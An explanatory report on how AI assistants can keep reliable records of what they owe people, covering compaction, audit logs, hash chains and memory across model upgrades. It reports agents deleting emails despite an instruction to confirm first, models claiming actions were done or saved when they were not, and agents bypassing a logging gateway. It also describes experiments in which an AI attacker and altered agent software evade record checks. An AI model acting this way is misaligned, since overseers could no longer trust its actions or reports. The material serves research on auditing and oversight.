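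Later training can change a disposition too. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematical answers it believed to be false. As the answers became more wrong, the share of its responses that were misaligned (at odds with how people want it to behave) rose from 4% to more than 60%. They found the same pattern when they updated a single fact, and the effect was stronger the more the model still believed the original.

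That is a reason not to keep balances in the same weights as the disposition to repay them. A model has no prior belief about Cleo's dinners, so the first update may do little harm. But each later update contradicts the one before it, and if the model still believed last week's balance, training it to state this week's could weaken its tendency to treat people fairly.

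## Can a model's context hold what is owed?

A balance is easier to keep current in the context than in the weights, because each booking adds a line of text and requires no retraining. A year of weekly dinners would take perhaps a thousand tokens, and a model with all 52 bookings in its context has all the information it needs to work out what Cleo is owed.

### When the record is in view

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models share out work when they can see how much everyone has had. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks to twelve members, one at a time, for about 100 rounds. The members were smaller language models that earned a commission for every task they received, whether or not they solved it. The prompt asked the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". After each assignment, the mayor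 saw a table of every member's task count, success rate and return on cost, along with the last three turns of the conversation.

Fairness here is 1 minus the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Three Thai dinners in a row, which leave the friends with 3, 3 and 0 wins, would have a fairness of 2/3. Efficiency is total reward divided by total cost, and the overall score multiplies the two. Shi and colleagues also ran simple rules for comparison:

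| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best score of the 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (fairest of the 20 models) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Most efficient members | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

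All 20 models spread the work less equally than random choice did, and only five scored better than it overall. A rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks, which takes a few lines of code, beat every model. The rule that favours efficient members also beat every model, so the models had not simply traded fairness for the best possible efficiency.

Other text in the context may have skewed the models' choices. The prompt listed the members' results on standard benchmarks, and some models kept favouring members with good benchmark results even after the table showed their actual performance. For Grok 4, the correlation between benchmark results and tasks received was 0.88. Shi and colleagues tried adding a warning to ten models' prompts that an unfair mayor risked dismissal. This raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but none of the ten became as fair as random choice. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's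 explanation to one short sentence lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

The models tested were from 2025. The prompt did not define a fair share, so an unequal split broke no stated rule. Because the table already included the task counts, the experiment measured the models' disposition to compensate and cannot show whether they would miscount if they had to add up the tasks themselves.

A model seems able to look up a single past event in its context reliably. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and asked whether particular addresses were on the list. The model was wrong 2% of the time. Working out a balance is harder, because the model has to find and add up every relevant entry.

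A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is in its context. Wang and colleagues placed a standing instruction at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, choose between a reply that followed the instruction and one that broke it. With the full history in context, the model chose correctly 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of history, compared with 46% to 51% without any instruction. When the instruction came after a short summary, directly before the question, the model chose correctly at least 93% of the time. For two smaller models, including the instruction in the full history changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

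Newer and larger models may do better, but the problem is easy to fix. A program can calculate Cleo's current balance and put it next to the request for the next booking, so the model doesn't have to work it out from months of chat.

### How compaction replaces the history

Once the history gets too long, what the model sees depends on compaction. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, popular coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all work in roughly the same way:

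1. The agent program adds every user message, model reply and tool result to the history.
2. Before each call to the model, it compares the length of the history with a threshold.
3. If the history is too long, the program sends it to a model and asks for a summary.
4. The summary replaces the history, and work continues from there.
5. The next compaction summarises that summary, together with whatever has happened since.

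The program often keeps the full transcript on disk, but going back to it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarizing 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, said she had told her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting. The agent reportedly began deleting her emails after her large inbox triggered compaction.

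Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest which of 460 emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted user wrote something like "Keep going." The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction, but in 30 of them afterwards.

The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction had survived (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The sessions came from 20 runs, each continued in five ways, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 separate runs.

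To measure the losses more widely, Wang and colleagues planted 15 different instructions, such as a request for metric units, in chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. On average, 17% of the instructions survived, but the rate ranged from 0% to 98%. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions and 6.7% in chats. The average would be about 23% without two crude methods, keeping only the last five turns and deleting individual words, which preserved almost nothing.

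Older instructions were generally more likely to be lost. In tool-use sessions, one version of gpt-oss-120b kept 80% of the instructions from the end of the history, 57% from the middle and 36% from the start. If the same is true of debts, those unpaid the longest are the most likely to be lost.

Telling the summarising model to preserve every standing instruction only partly works. In chats, it raised the share of instructions that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. Telling it to keep every balance might therefore also fail more often than it succeeds, at least with models like these.

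### Keeping a list outside the summary

Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping lasting instructions in a separate list instead of relying on the summariser to preserve them. A small model reads each user message as it arrives. If the message contains an instruction meant to last, the model adds one sentence to the list, with a short quotation from the message as evidence. At each compaction, the program attaches the list to the end of the summary. Between 90% and 95% of the planted instructions survived, and the share of correct choices rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

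The list is a small external ledger. It sits outside the text the model summarises, so a poor summary can't damage it, and anyone with access can compare an entry with the user's own words. The main model and the summariser are unchanged, which suggests the earlier losses came from where the information was kept.

It would still need changes before it could hold balances. The small model is also given the assistant's previous reply, but only to work out what a phrase like "do that going forward" refers to. It lists only what users ask for, so it would not record the bookings, which the assistant makes. It adds entries without removing old ones, so "Cleo is owed a dinner" would stay on the list after she had eaten her pizza. To track debts, the program would have to log each booking as it happened and recalculate the balances from the log.

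### Instructions about conduct disappear first

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from people in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The instructions in the coding sessions were part of the work being done, whereas Wang and colleagues had inserted theirs into unrelated conversations.

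The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also reread its half-finished program to see what it was building, but a request to leave a certain file alone may exist only in the conversation. A debt to Cleo is like that request, because the assistant can book the next dinner without remembering it.

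Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. In another test, agents had to rebuild existing software under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. About a third of the rules were left after ten compactions, compared with the roughly 3% that would have been left if each compaction had removed the same share as the first. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, because summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73.

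An operator who watches only task scores could easily miss this, because earlier and more frequent compaction hardly changed those scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### What a short summary cannot contain

Some losses are unavoidable however good the summariser is. Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a message between two people. Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob at most B bits. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from her message alone. They proved that, for any given limit on errors, the shortest summary that meets the limit is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob meet it. Mathematicians have worked out that length for many kinds of question.

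The same reasoning applies to the three friends, who have 520 dinners over ten years, each either Thai or pizza. A summary that always lets them look up what they ate in any given week needs 520 bits, because each of the 2⁵²⁰ possible histories needs its own summary. A summary that records only how many pizza dinners Cleo has had needs just 10 bits, because there are 521 possible answers. A short summary can therefore hold a balance without the evidence for it.

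For a large service, even the balances may not fit in the model's context. If 100,000 people can each have any of 16 balances, a summary needs at least 400,000 bits to record everyone's balance correctly.

Real summaries can be much less accurate than their size allows. Tirmazi and colleagues ran Anthropic's compaction feature on the list of 15,000 web addresses, and told the model that it would only have to say whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, and afterwards the model was wrong 51% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. A *Bloom filter* of the same size, a compact data structure designed for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time. The summaries had described what typical addresses looked like. A summary of thousands of balances could similarly describe which sorts of customers tend to be owed something, without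 showing what any particular customer is owed.

The evidence covers one feature and one task, and the theory covers a single compaction. A later compaction starts from the earlier summary, so it can't restore what that summary left out unless the agent looks it up elsewhere. How quickly errors grow over many compactions is still an open problem.

### Promises with nothing behind them

An assistant can also promise to remember a debt when it has no way to do so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. A promise is *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or in the program that runs it could carry it out. This can be checked as soon as the agent makes the promise.

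The assistant's promise that "Cleo can choose next time" would be empty if the friends start a new chat each week and the assistant has no memory tool. In one continuous chat, the assistant could keep it, because the words would stay in its context at least until compaction.

Tang and colleagues gave four open models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and remembering a preference. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, 45.9% of their replies failed, with 37.2% making empty promises and 8.7% reporting an action as done when it had not happened. The models failed most often when asked to remember something for next time, in 82% of replies. Even with a memory tool available, 10.4% of replies said something had been saved when the model had not called the tool.

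The automatic judge was stricter than the human annotators, and a conservative correction lowers the overall failure rate from 45.9% to 31.5%. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, which was also tested. It rated only 4.4% of its own replies without tools as failures, mostly because it had declined or explained what the user could do instead.

The researchers compared three remedies. They could state the facts about what the agent can do after its reply, add instructions on when to use a tool and when to say no, or check each finished reply and have the model rewrite any that failed. For the four open models, the changes in percentage points were:

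| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it changes only the words. If the assistant has told Cleo that it saved her debt, the corrected reply drops that claim but leaves the debt unrecorded. The program would have to record the debt itself, as an agent with a ledger of its promises would.

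### How balances differ from instructions and promises

None of these experiments tested whether a model can keep track of a balance through compaction. They tested standing instructions and promises, which are proxies for a balance because all three arise at one time and matter later, and an assistant can keep working after losing any of them.

Balances might survive better than the proxies suggest. In a chat that is only about dinners, the past bookings are a record of the task's progress, which summaries tend to keep. The system can also recalculate a lost balance from the restaurants' confirmation emails if they still exist, whereas a spoken rule about deleting emails may have no other copy.

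In other ways, a balance is more fragile than an instruction, which is usually one sentence that stays the same. A balance follows from dozens of bookings, changes after each one, and may never appear in the chat as a number. A summary that the group has "mostly eaten Thai food" would be accurate, but the assistant couldn't work out from it whether this week's dinner should be pizza. A summary could also preserve an old balance that later summaries then copy, or keep the number and lose the rule behind it. These errors are harder to notice than missing emails, because one more Thai dinner looks like an ordinary majority decision.

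Cleo could protect her balance by bringing it up herself. Wang and colleagues found that repeating an instruction made it more likely to survive, though most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions. Recent statements also usually lasted better than old ones. If the same holds for debts, an assistant that relies on summaries will do the most for the friend who complains often and recently, even if it owes another friend more.

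## What makes an external record reliable?

An assistant that keeps a ledger doesn't have to favour whoever complained last. But the ledger's entries may be too vague to use, someone may alter them, and the program may leave some decisions out.

### What an entry should contain

An entry needs enough detail for somebody who wasn't there to work out who gained and who lost. For a third Thai dinner in a row, it could look like this:

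| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Dinner in week 3 for Ana, Ben and Cleo |
| Options | Thai (Ana and Ben want it), pizza (Cleo wants it) |
| Choice | Thai; the restaurant confirmed the booking |
| People affected | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Estimated gain or loss | Ana 1, Ben 1, Cleo 0 |
| Valuation rule | One point for a preferred dinner, fair shares by Lackner's formula, version 1 |
| Model | Name and version of the model and of the booking program |
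| Correction | None (otherwise, the number of the earlier entry that this one corrects) |

The rejected options belong in the entry because a loss depends on the alternatives. If the pizza place was closed that week, Cleo still missed out, but the assistant could not have done better. The rule needs a version number because the friends may change it later, and a score of 1 could then mean something different in July than it did in May.

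*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an eight-field record format for AI agents in general. It has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the action the software carried out, and what changed as a result. If snow cancelled a pizza dinner, a log of proposals alone would credit Cleo with a meal she never ate. The other fields cover the version of the policy that applied, any human approval, the sources the model used, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. No field records who gained or lost, so an operator would have to add one to calculate balances.

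A record's reliability also depends on when it is made. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), compliance guides advise creating each record when the event happens rather than reconstructing it after the work is finished. An assistant that recorded a month of dinners on the last day might have only a compacted summary to work from.

### Recalculating the balances

The log of decisions is the evidence, and the balances are calculated from it. Anyone with the log and the rule can *replay* the decisions by starting everyone at zero and going through the entries in order. For the three Thai dinners, this gives Cleo a balance of +1. The program can store that number to save time, but if it differs from a correct replay, the stored number is wrong.

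Replay also helps when people disagree about how to measure losses, because they can run the same entries through another rule. Under any rule, everyone will get the same result only if the arithmetic is exact. A program that stores Cleo's weekly share as 0.33 instead of one third will be off by one dinner after 300 weeks. A replay should also use the gains and losses in the log instead of having a language model estimate them again, since the model might give a different answer.

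### How a hash chain exposes an alteration

*Append-only storage* lets a program add entries but not change or delete them. This prevents accidental changes and stops ordinary users from altering past entries, but whoever controls the storage may be able to bypass the restriction. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, to calculate each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint.

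A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Write each dinner as its week number followed by 1 for Thai or 2 for pizza, so Thai in week two is 21. Add the previous fingerprint (0 for the first entry), square the result, and keep the last three digits. Now suppose someone changes week two from Thai to pizza:

| Week | Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
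| 1 | Thai (11) | 121 | Thai (11) | 121 |
| 2 | Thai (21) | 164 | Pizza (22) | 449 |
| 3 | Thai (31) | 025 | Thai (31) | 400 |

The change cuts Cleo's balance from +1 to 0, so her debt disappears. If the person changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 449 for week two but find 164 in the log. If the person also replaces 164 with 449, the mismatch moves to week three. The toy version would be easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible fingerprints. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

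An honest correction can change the same fact without breaking the chain. If the friends did eat pizza in week two, the program adds a fourth entry recording that and leaves the second unchanged. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for controlling and logging what AI agents do, also corrects history by adding to it. Replaying the entries can then show both what Cleo was owed and what information the assistant had at the time, which matters if the mistake affected the week-three booking.

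### Keeping a fingerprint somewhere else

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and replace all the fingerprints after it. The chain 121, 449, 400 is valid, and only someone who kept the old final fingerprint, 025, can tell that it isn't the original. Kodathala (2026), who describes *aiAuthZ*, a system that checks and logs agents' actions, acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite the entire log undetected unless the latest fingerprint is also stored elsewhere. Storing it outside the operator's control is called *anchoring*.

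The anchor should include the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that any chain stays valid after someone cuts off its end, so a shortened log looks just like one that was always short. For the three friends, posting a message such as "3 entries, ending in 025" in their group chat after each dinner would be enough.

The anchor does little good if the operator can change it too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator. The operator can also rewrite the record of anything that happened since the last anchor, so it matters how often anchors are made. If the message went out once a month, the operator could rewrite the records of about four dinners at a time.

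Bindschaedler and colleagues compared several kinds of anchor. They consider write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. If the parties agree on an intermediary in advance, a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain, a database that many participants copy and jointly maintain. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties share no trusted intermediary. Anchoring 100,000 entries this way cost $2.30 in their tests. In tests that mostly used artificial workloads, their full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people.

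Anchoring 100 entries at a time using a *Merkle tree* kept the cost down. The program hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. A person needs only about seven other hashes to check that her entry is in a batch of 100. A service with thousands of users could therefore let each user check their own entries without seeing anyone else's.

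### Decisions that never reach the log

A chain can be valid even though a dinner is missing. If the program never records week two, the fingerprints for weeks one and three are 121 and 104, which follow the rule, but Cleo's balance comes out as 2/3 instead of 1. With weekly dinners, the gap would be noticeable unless the program falsely recorded that nobody went out that week. A service that makes decisions at irregular times has no schedule to compare the log with.

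Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes *integrity* (nobody has changed the entries) from *completeness* (every event has an entry), and proves that integrity does not establish completeness by comparing two possible histories. Suppose an operator claims that every booking followed the agreed rule. In one history, the assistant made three bookings that followed the rule and logged them all. In the other, it also made a fourth that broke the rule and didn't log it, so the log is the same in both.

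The log is identical in both histories, including its signatures, hash chain and anchors, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the auditor can only call it undecidable.

The solution is a record that the operator doesn't write, such as the restaurants' own booking lists. One confirmed booking that broke the rule is enough to refute the claim, but to support it, the auditor needs evidence that no booking is missing.

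A second record can still leave doubt about what happened. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a company's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account. Similarly, a restaurant bill on Ana's card might be for a dinner she had without the others.

### An experiment with false records

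Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. The software around an AI agent passes messages to and from the model, runs its tools, and usually writes the record of what happened. Dai and colleagues changed one such program, the coding assistant aider, to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced.

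The program also calculated a hash chain over its own record. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, as intended, because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them. Dai and colleagues also kept a log outside the program's control, covering every message to and from the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. They exposed all 28 false records by comparing the program's records with this log in both directions. The outside log contained the 14 missing replies but none of the 14 invented sentences.

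This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false. For a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting records from 84 new runs, then altered copies of some of those records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no unaltered records. On an earlier set, it detected 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. An operator should expect to make similar adjustments.

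Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record to compare it with. The language model that best distinguished altered records from unaltered ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, left some of the model's rejected requests out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

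The researchers' attempts to fool the comparison suggest that, in a ledger of debts, each item in the outside log should confirm only one entry. An AI attacker got past the comparison 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. After the researchers added this rule, all 50 of the attacker's next attempts failed. Without it, an operator could similarly enter one real pizza dinner twice to cancel Cleo's debt.

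The outside record should also come from a source that doesn't depend on what the model was shown. In another experiment, the program changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw it, so the message log contained the false result too. The process log revealed the change because it had recorded the failure. For the dinners, the restaurant's list would show what the assistant actually booked, while a copy of its messages would show only what it believed it had booked.

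An outside log also has to cover every way the system can act. Kodathala tested two agent systems in which requests were supposed to go through a separate gateway that logged them. When the agents' built-in tools were left on, the model used those instead and never contacted the gateway. Racioppi's design would prevent this by having the connected services accept requests only from the gateway, but it has no test results yet.

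An outside source, such as a restaurant, may be able to confirm what was decided, but it can't confirm that Cleo wanted pizza. Losses depend on what people wanted, so Cleo needs to be able to see how the ledger describes her preferences and object if it is wrong.

### Deleting personal data

A ledger of dinners shows where three people were every week, and a ledger of welfare decisions would be much more sensitive. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have their data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw their consent or the data is no longer needed. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes exceptions, including some cases where erasure would conflict with freedom of expression. But if an operator deletes an entry from a hash chain, nobody can recalculate the fingerprints that follow it.

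One solution is to keep the personal details outside the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system encrypts each entry's details, stores them separately, and puts a hash of them in the chain. Each entry has its own key, but the system calculates every key from one master secret. Destroying a key therefore doesn't erase the details if the operator still has the secret and can calculate the key again. Deleting the encrypted details would erase them and leave the chain intact. Kodathala's system does this by clearing the encrypted contents and keeping the rows. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes encrypting each person's data with a separate key and revoking that key to make the data unreadable. This would let an operator erase Cleo's part of the record of a dinner without erasing Ana's and Ben's.

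The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, describes the limits of these methods in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Encrypted personal data is still personal data. Destroying the key does not help if somebody has already copied it, and advances in technology may eventually break the encryption. Under the guidelines, technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR. The Board wrote them for blockchains, so applying them to a log on one operator's server is partly an analogy.

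A hash can also reveal personal data. If an entry can only be "Thai" or "pizza", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches the record. The EDPB therefore recommends adding a long random value or secret key before hashing, and storing it off the blockchain. Once the operator destroys that value or key and the original details, nobody should be able to trace the hash back to those details, unless someone kept a copy.

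Copies of deleted data are easy to overlook. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that entries deleted from vector databases, which AI systems often use to search stored text, could still be reconstructed from what remained in storage, so an empty search result does not prove that the data is gone.

Erasure also limits replay. According to *Decision Trace Schema*, an auditor can still check after erasure that the inputs are consistent, but cannot reconstruct the circumstances of the decision. In a shared ledger, one person's erasure request can affect everyone. If the operator erases Cleo's preferences for three Thai dinners, an auditor can't tell whether she disagreed with the others. Ana's fair share could then be anywhere from 2 to 3 dinners, and her balance anywhere from −1 to 0.

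The operator could record Ana's and Ben's balances before erasing Cleo's data, and ask both to confirm them. Later auditors would have to accept those numbers as a starting point. Or the operator could delete old entries whenever everyone's balance is zero, which happens every third week under Perpetual PAV. That would remove personal data without losing any debts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

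Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, these logs are meant to help trace what happened, monitor systems after release, identify risks, and support oversight. High-risk systems include some that make decisions about jobs, credit or public benefits, but would not normally include an assistant that books dinners for friends.

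The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates that now apply:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

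Under Article 19 of the Act, companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, gives the same six-month minimum for organisations that use the systems.

A duty to log decisions does not require keeping balances or compensating anyone. A log could list every decision a system made without showing what the people affected wanted or what their fair share was. Zhao also notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

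Debts can also outlast the minimum period. If the dinner assistant kept its log for only six months, about 26 entries would be left after a year. A replay that started from zero would miss anything the friends still owed Cleo from the first half of the year, unless the operator had also saved the balances from the six-month mark.

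## What survives when the model is replaced?

A debt can outlast the model that was in use when it arose. OpenAI plans to shut off developers' access to GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in the model's version name. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. The model can also change without the operator doing anything. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December 2026. A dinner assistant built on either would keep working, but its operator might not know that the model had changed.

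The table shows what happens to a balance in six kinds of store. A *new base model* is a newer model from the same company, and a *new provider* is a switch to another company's model. A *search index* contains passages of text, each with a list of numbers that a separate *embedding model* calculates. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can find the passages closest in meaning to a question.

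Cells with an asterisk rest on experiments, and the others follow from how the systems are built.

| Store | New session | Compaction | Fine-tuning | New base model | New provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kept | Kept | Partly lost* | Lost | Lost |
| Adapter | Kept | Kept | Still loads, but can work less well* | Lost if the layers differ | Lost unless converted |
| Context | Lost unless reloaded | Often lost* | Kept | Text can carry over, with mixed effects* | Readable text can carry over, encrypted summaries can't |
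| Model-written notes | Kept | Kept | Text kept | Text kept | Text kept, but its value depends on which model wrote it* |
| Search index | Kept | Kept | Kept | Needs a full rebuild if the embedding model changes* | Needs a full rebuild if the embedding model changes* |
| Structured ledger | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, and about equally usable* |

The experiments were about facts, preferences, instructions and coding work, so applying their results to balances is an inference. The table cells on fine-tuned weights and compaction are based on the earlier experiments on fading edits and incomplete summaries.

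### Weights and adapters

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of its models together with the models they are based on. Balances that an operator had trained into a version of GPT-4.1 would become unavailable on 14 January 2027. The operator couldn't then train them into a replacement on the same self-serve platform, because OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs there on 6 January.

An adapter is a separate file, so an operator can keep it after replacing the model, but it may not fit the new one. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters that learn a phone user's habits, such as which of 15 tags the user would give a film. An adapter for Qwen3-4B does not fit Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers instead of 36 and uses a different kind of attention in most of them.

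An adapter that loads into the new model can still lose accuracy. When Chen and colleagues moved adapters from Qwen3-4B to a further-trained version with the same layers, average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also reports that an old adapter's performance depends on how the base model has changed.

*Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a way to convert adapters between models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma without any training data, and reports that they transfer well. But when Chen and colleagues tried a different conversion method on Microsoft's Phi models, the new model's accuracy was 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter.

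### A test of four kinds of memory

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested the stores outside the model. Goyal and Ray generated 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each, including some about facts that had changed and statements that contradicted each other. The correct answers were random codes, so the models could not know them from training and a program could mark the responses exactly.

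They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba, and stored each history in four formats:

- the complete text
- a search index, which gave the model the eight passages closest to each question
- notes written by a model, up to a size limit
- fixed-schema records, in which a model filled in values under relation names set in advance, such as "project A, deadline, Friday"

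A change of model can affect both how a memory is written and how it is read, so Goyal and Ray varied the two separately. Each model wrote its own notes and records, then answered questions from its own and from the other model's. Comparing the two scores for the same reader isolates the effect of the writer:

| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's | Change in points |
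|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

For the fixed-schema records, the average gap between own and inherited memory was +0.04 percentage points. With the complete text, which no model had to write, Llama scored 71% and Qwen 91%.

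Both models did better with Qwen's notes. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes contained 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's only 64.5%, although Llama's were longer. Goyal and Ray also had Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style, but this did not raise accuracy. The inherited notes were therefore poor mainly because they lacked facts, and an operator who upgrades to a better model still has the notes the worse one wrote.

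Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray fixed four predictions, each of which required an effect of more than five points:

| Prediction | Estimate in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose performance when the other model wrote them | −1.47 | Failed |
| Notes lose more than fixed-schema records do | −1.51 | Failed |
| A half-updated search index is less accurate than a fully updated one | +6.95 | Passed |
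| Repairing notes from the full history works better than repairing them from the notes alone | +8.90 | Passed |

The first two predictions failed because they averaged both directions, so Llama's gain cancelled Qwen's loss. The comparison by direction was not a planned test, but its differences of 10 and 13 points are large next to the margin of about two points on each score. Notes can get much worse or much better when the model changes, so this study does not show that they generally get worse.

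### Half-updated search indexes

To test the third prediction, Goyal and Ray replaced the embedding model with a newer version. Recalculating the numbers for every passage raised the accuracy of answers from 42.6% to 54.5%, a gain of 11.90 points. When they recalculated only half, the gain was 4.96 points. Both versions produce lists of numbers of the same length, so the program accepts a mixture without an error message, but similar passages no longer reliably have similar numbers.

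Even without an upgrade, search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. The search method was basic, and a better one would probably have found more. But retrieving only the closest passages is the wrong way to calculate a balance. To work out what Cleo is owed after a year, the assistant needs all 52 bookings, and leaving out a few pizza dinners would make it seem that she is owed more than she is.

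### Repairing an inherited memory

Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the inherited memories. A repair succeeded if the new model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with a memory built for it from scratch. The table shows how many of the 48 histories met this target:

| Repair | From Llama to Qwen | From Qwen to Llama | Typical cost when it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes using only the old notes | 0 | 0 | – |
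| Rewrite the notes using the full history | 34 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Rebuild the search index | 48 | 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the fixed-schema records | 48 | 48 | Almost nothing |

Rewriting the notes without the history never worked, since a new model can't restore a fact that the old one left out. With the history, Qwen repaired 34 of the 48. Llama repaired none because it reached its output limit before finishing every time, so a higher limit might have changed that. The target for notes was also modest, because Qwen answered only 47% of questions correctly from notes it had written itself. A successful repair could therefore still leave more than half of the answers wrong.

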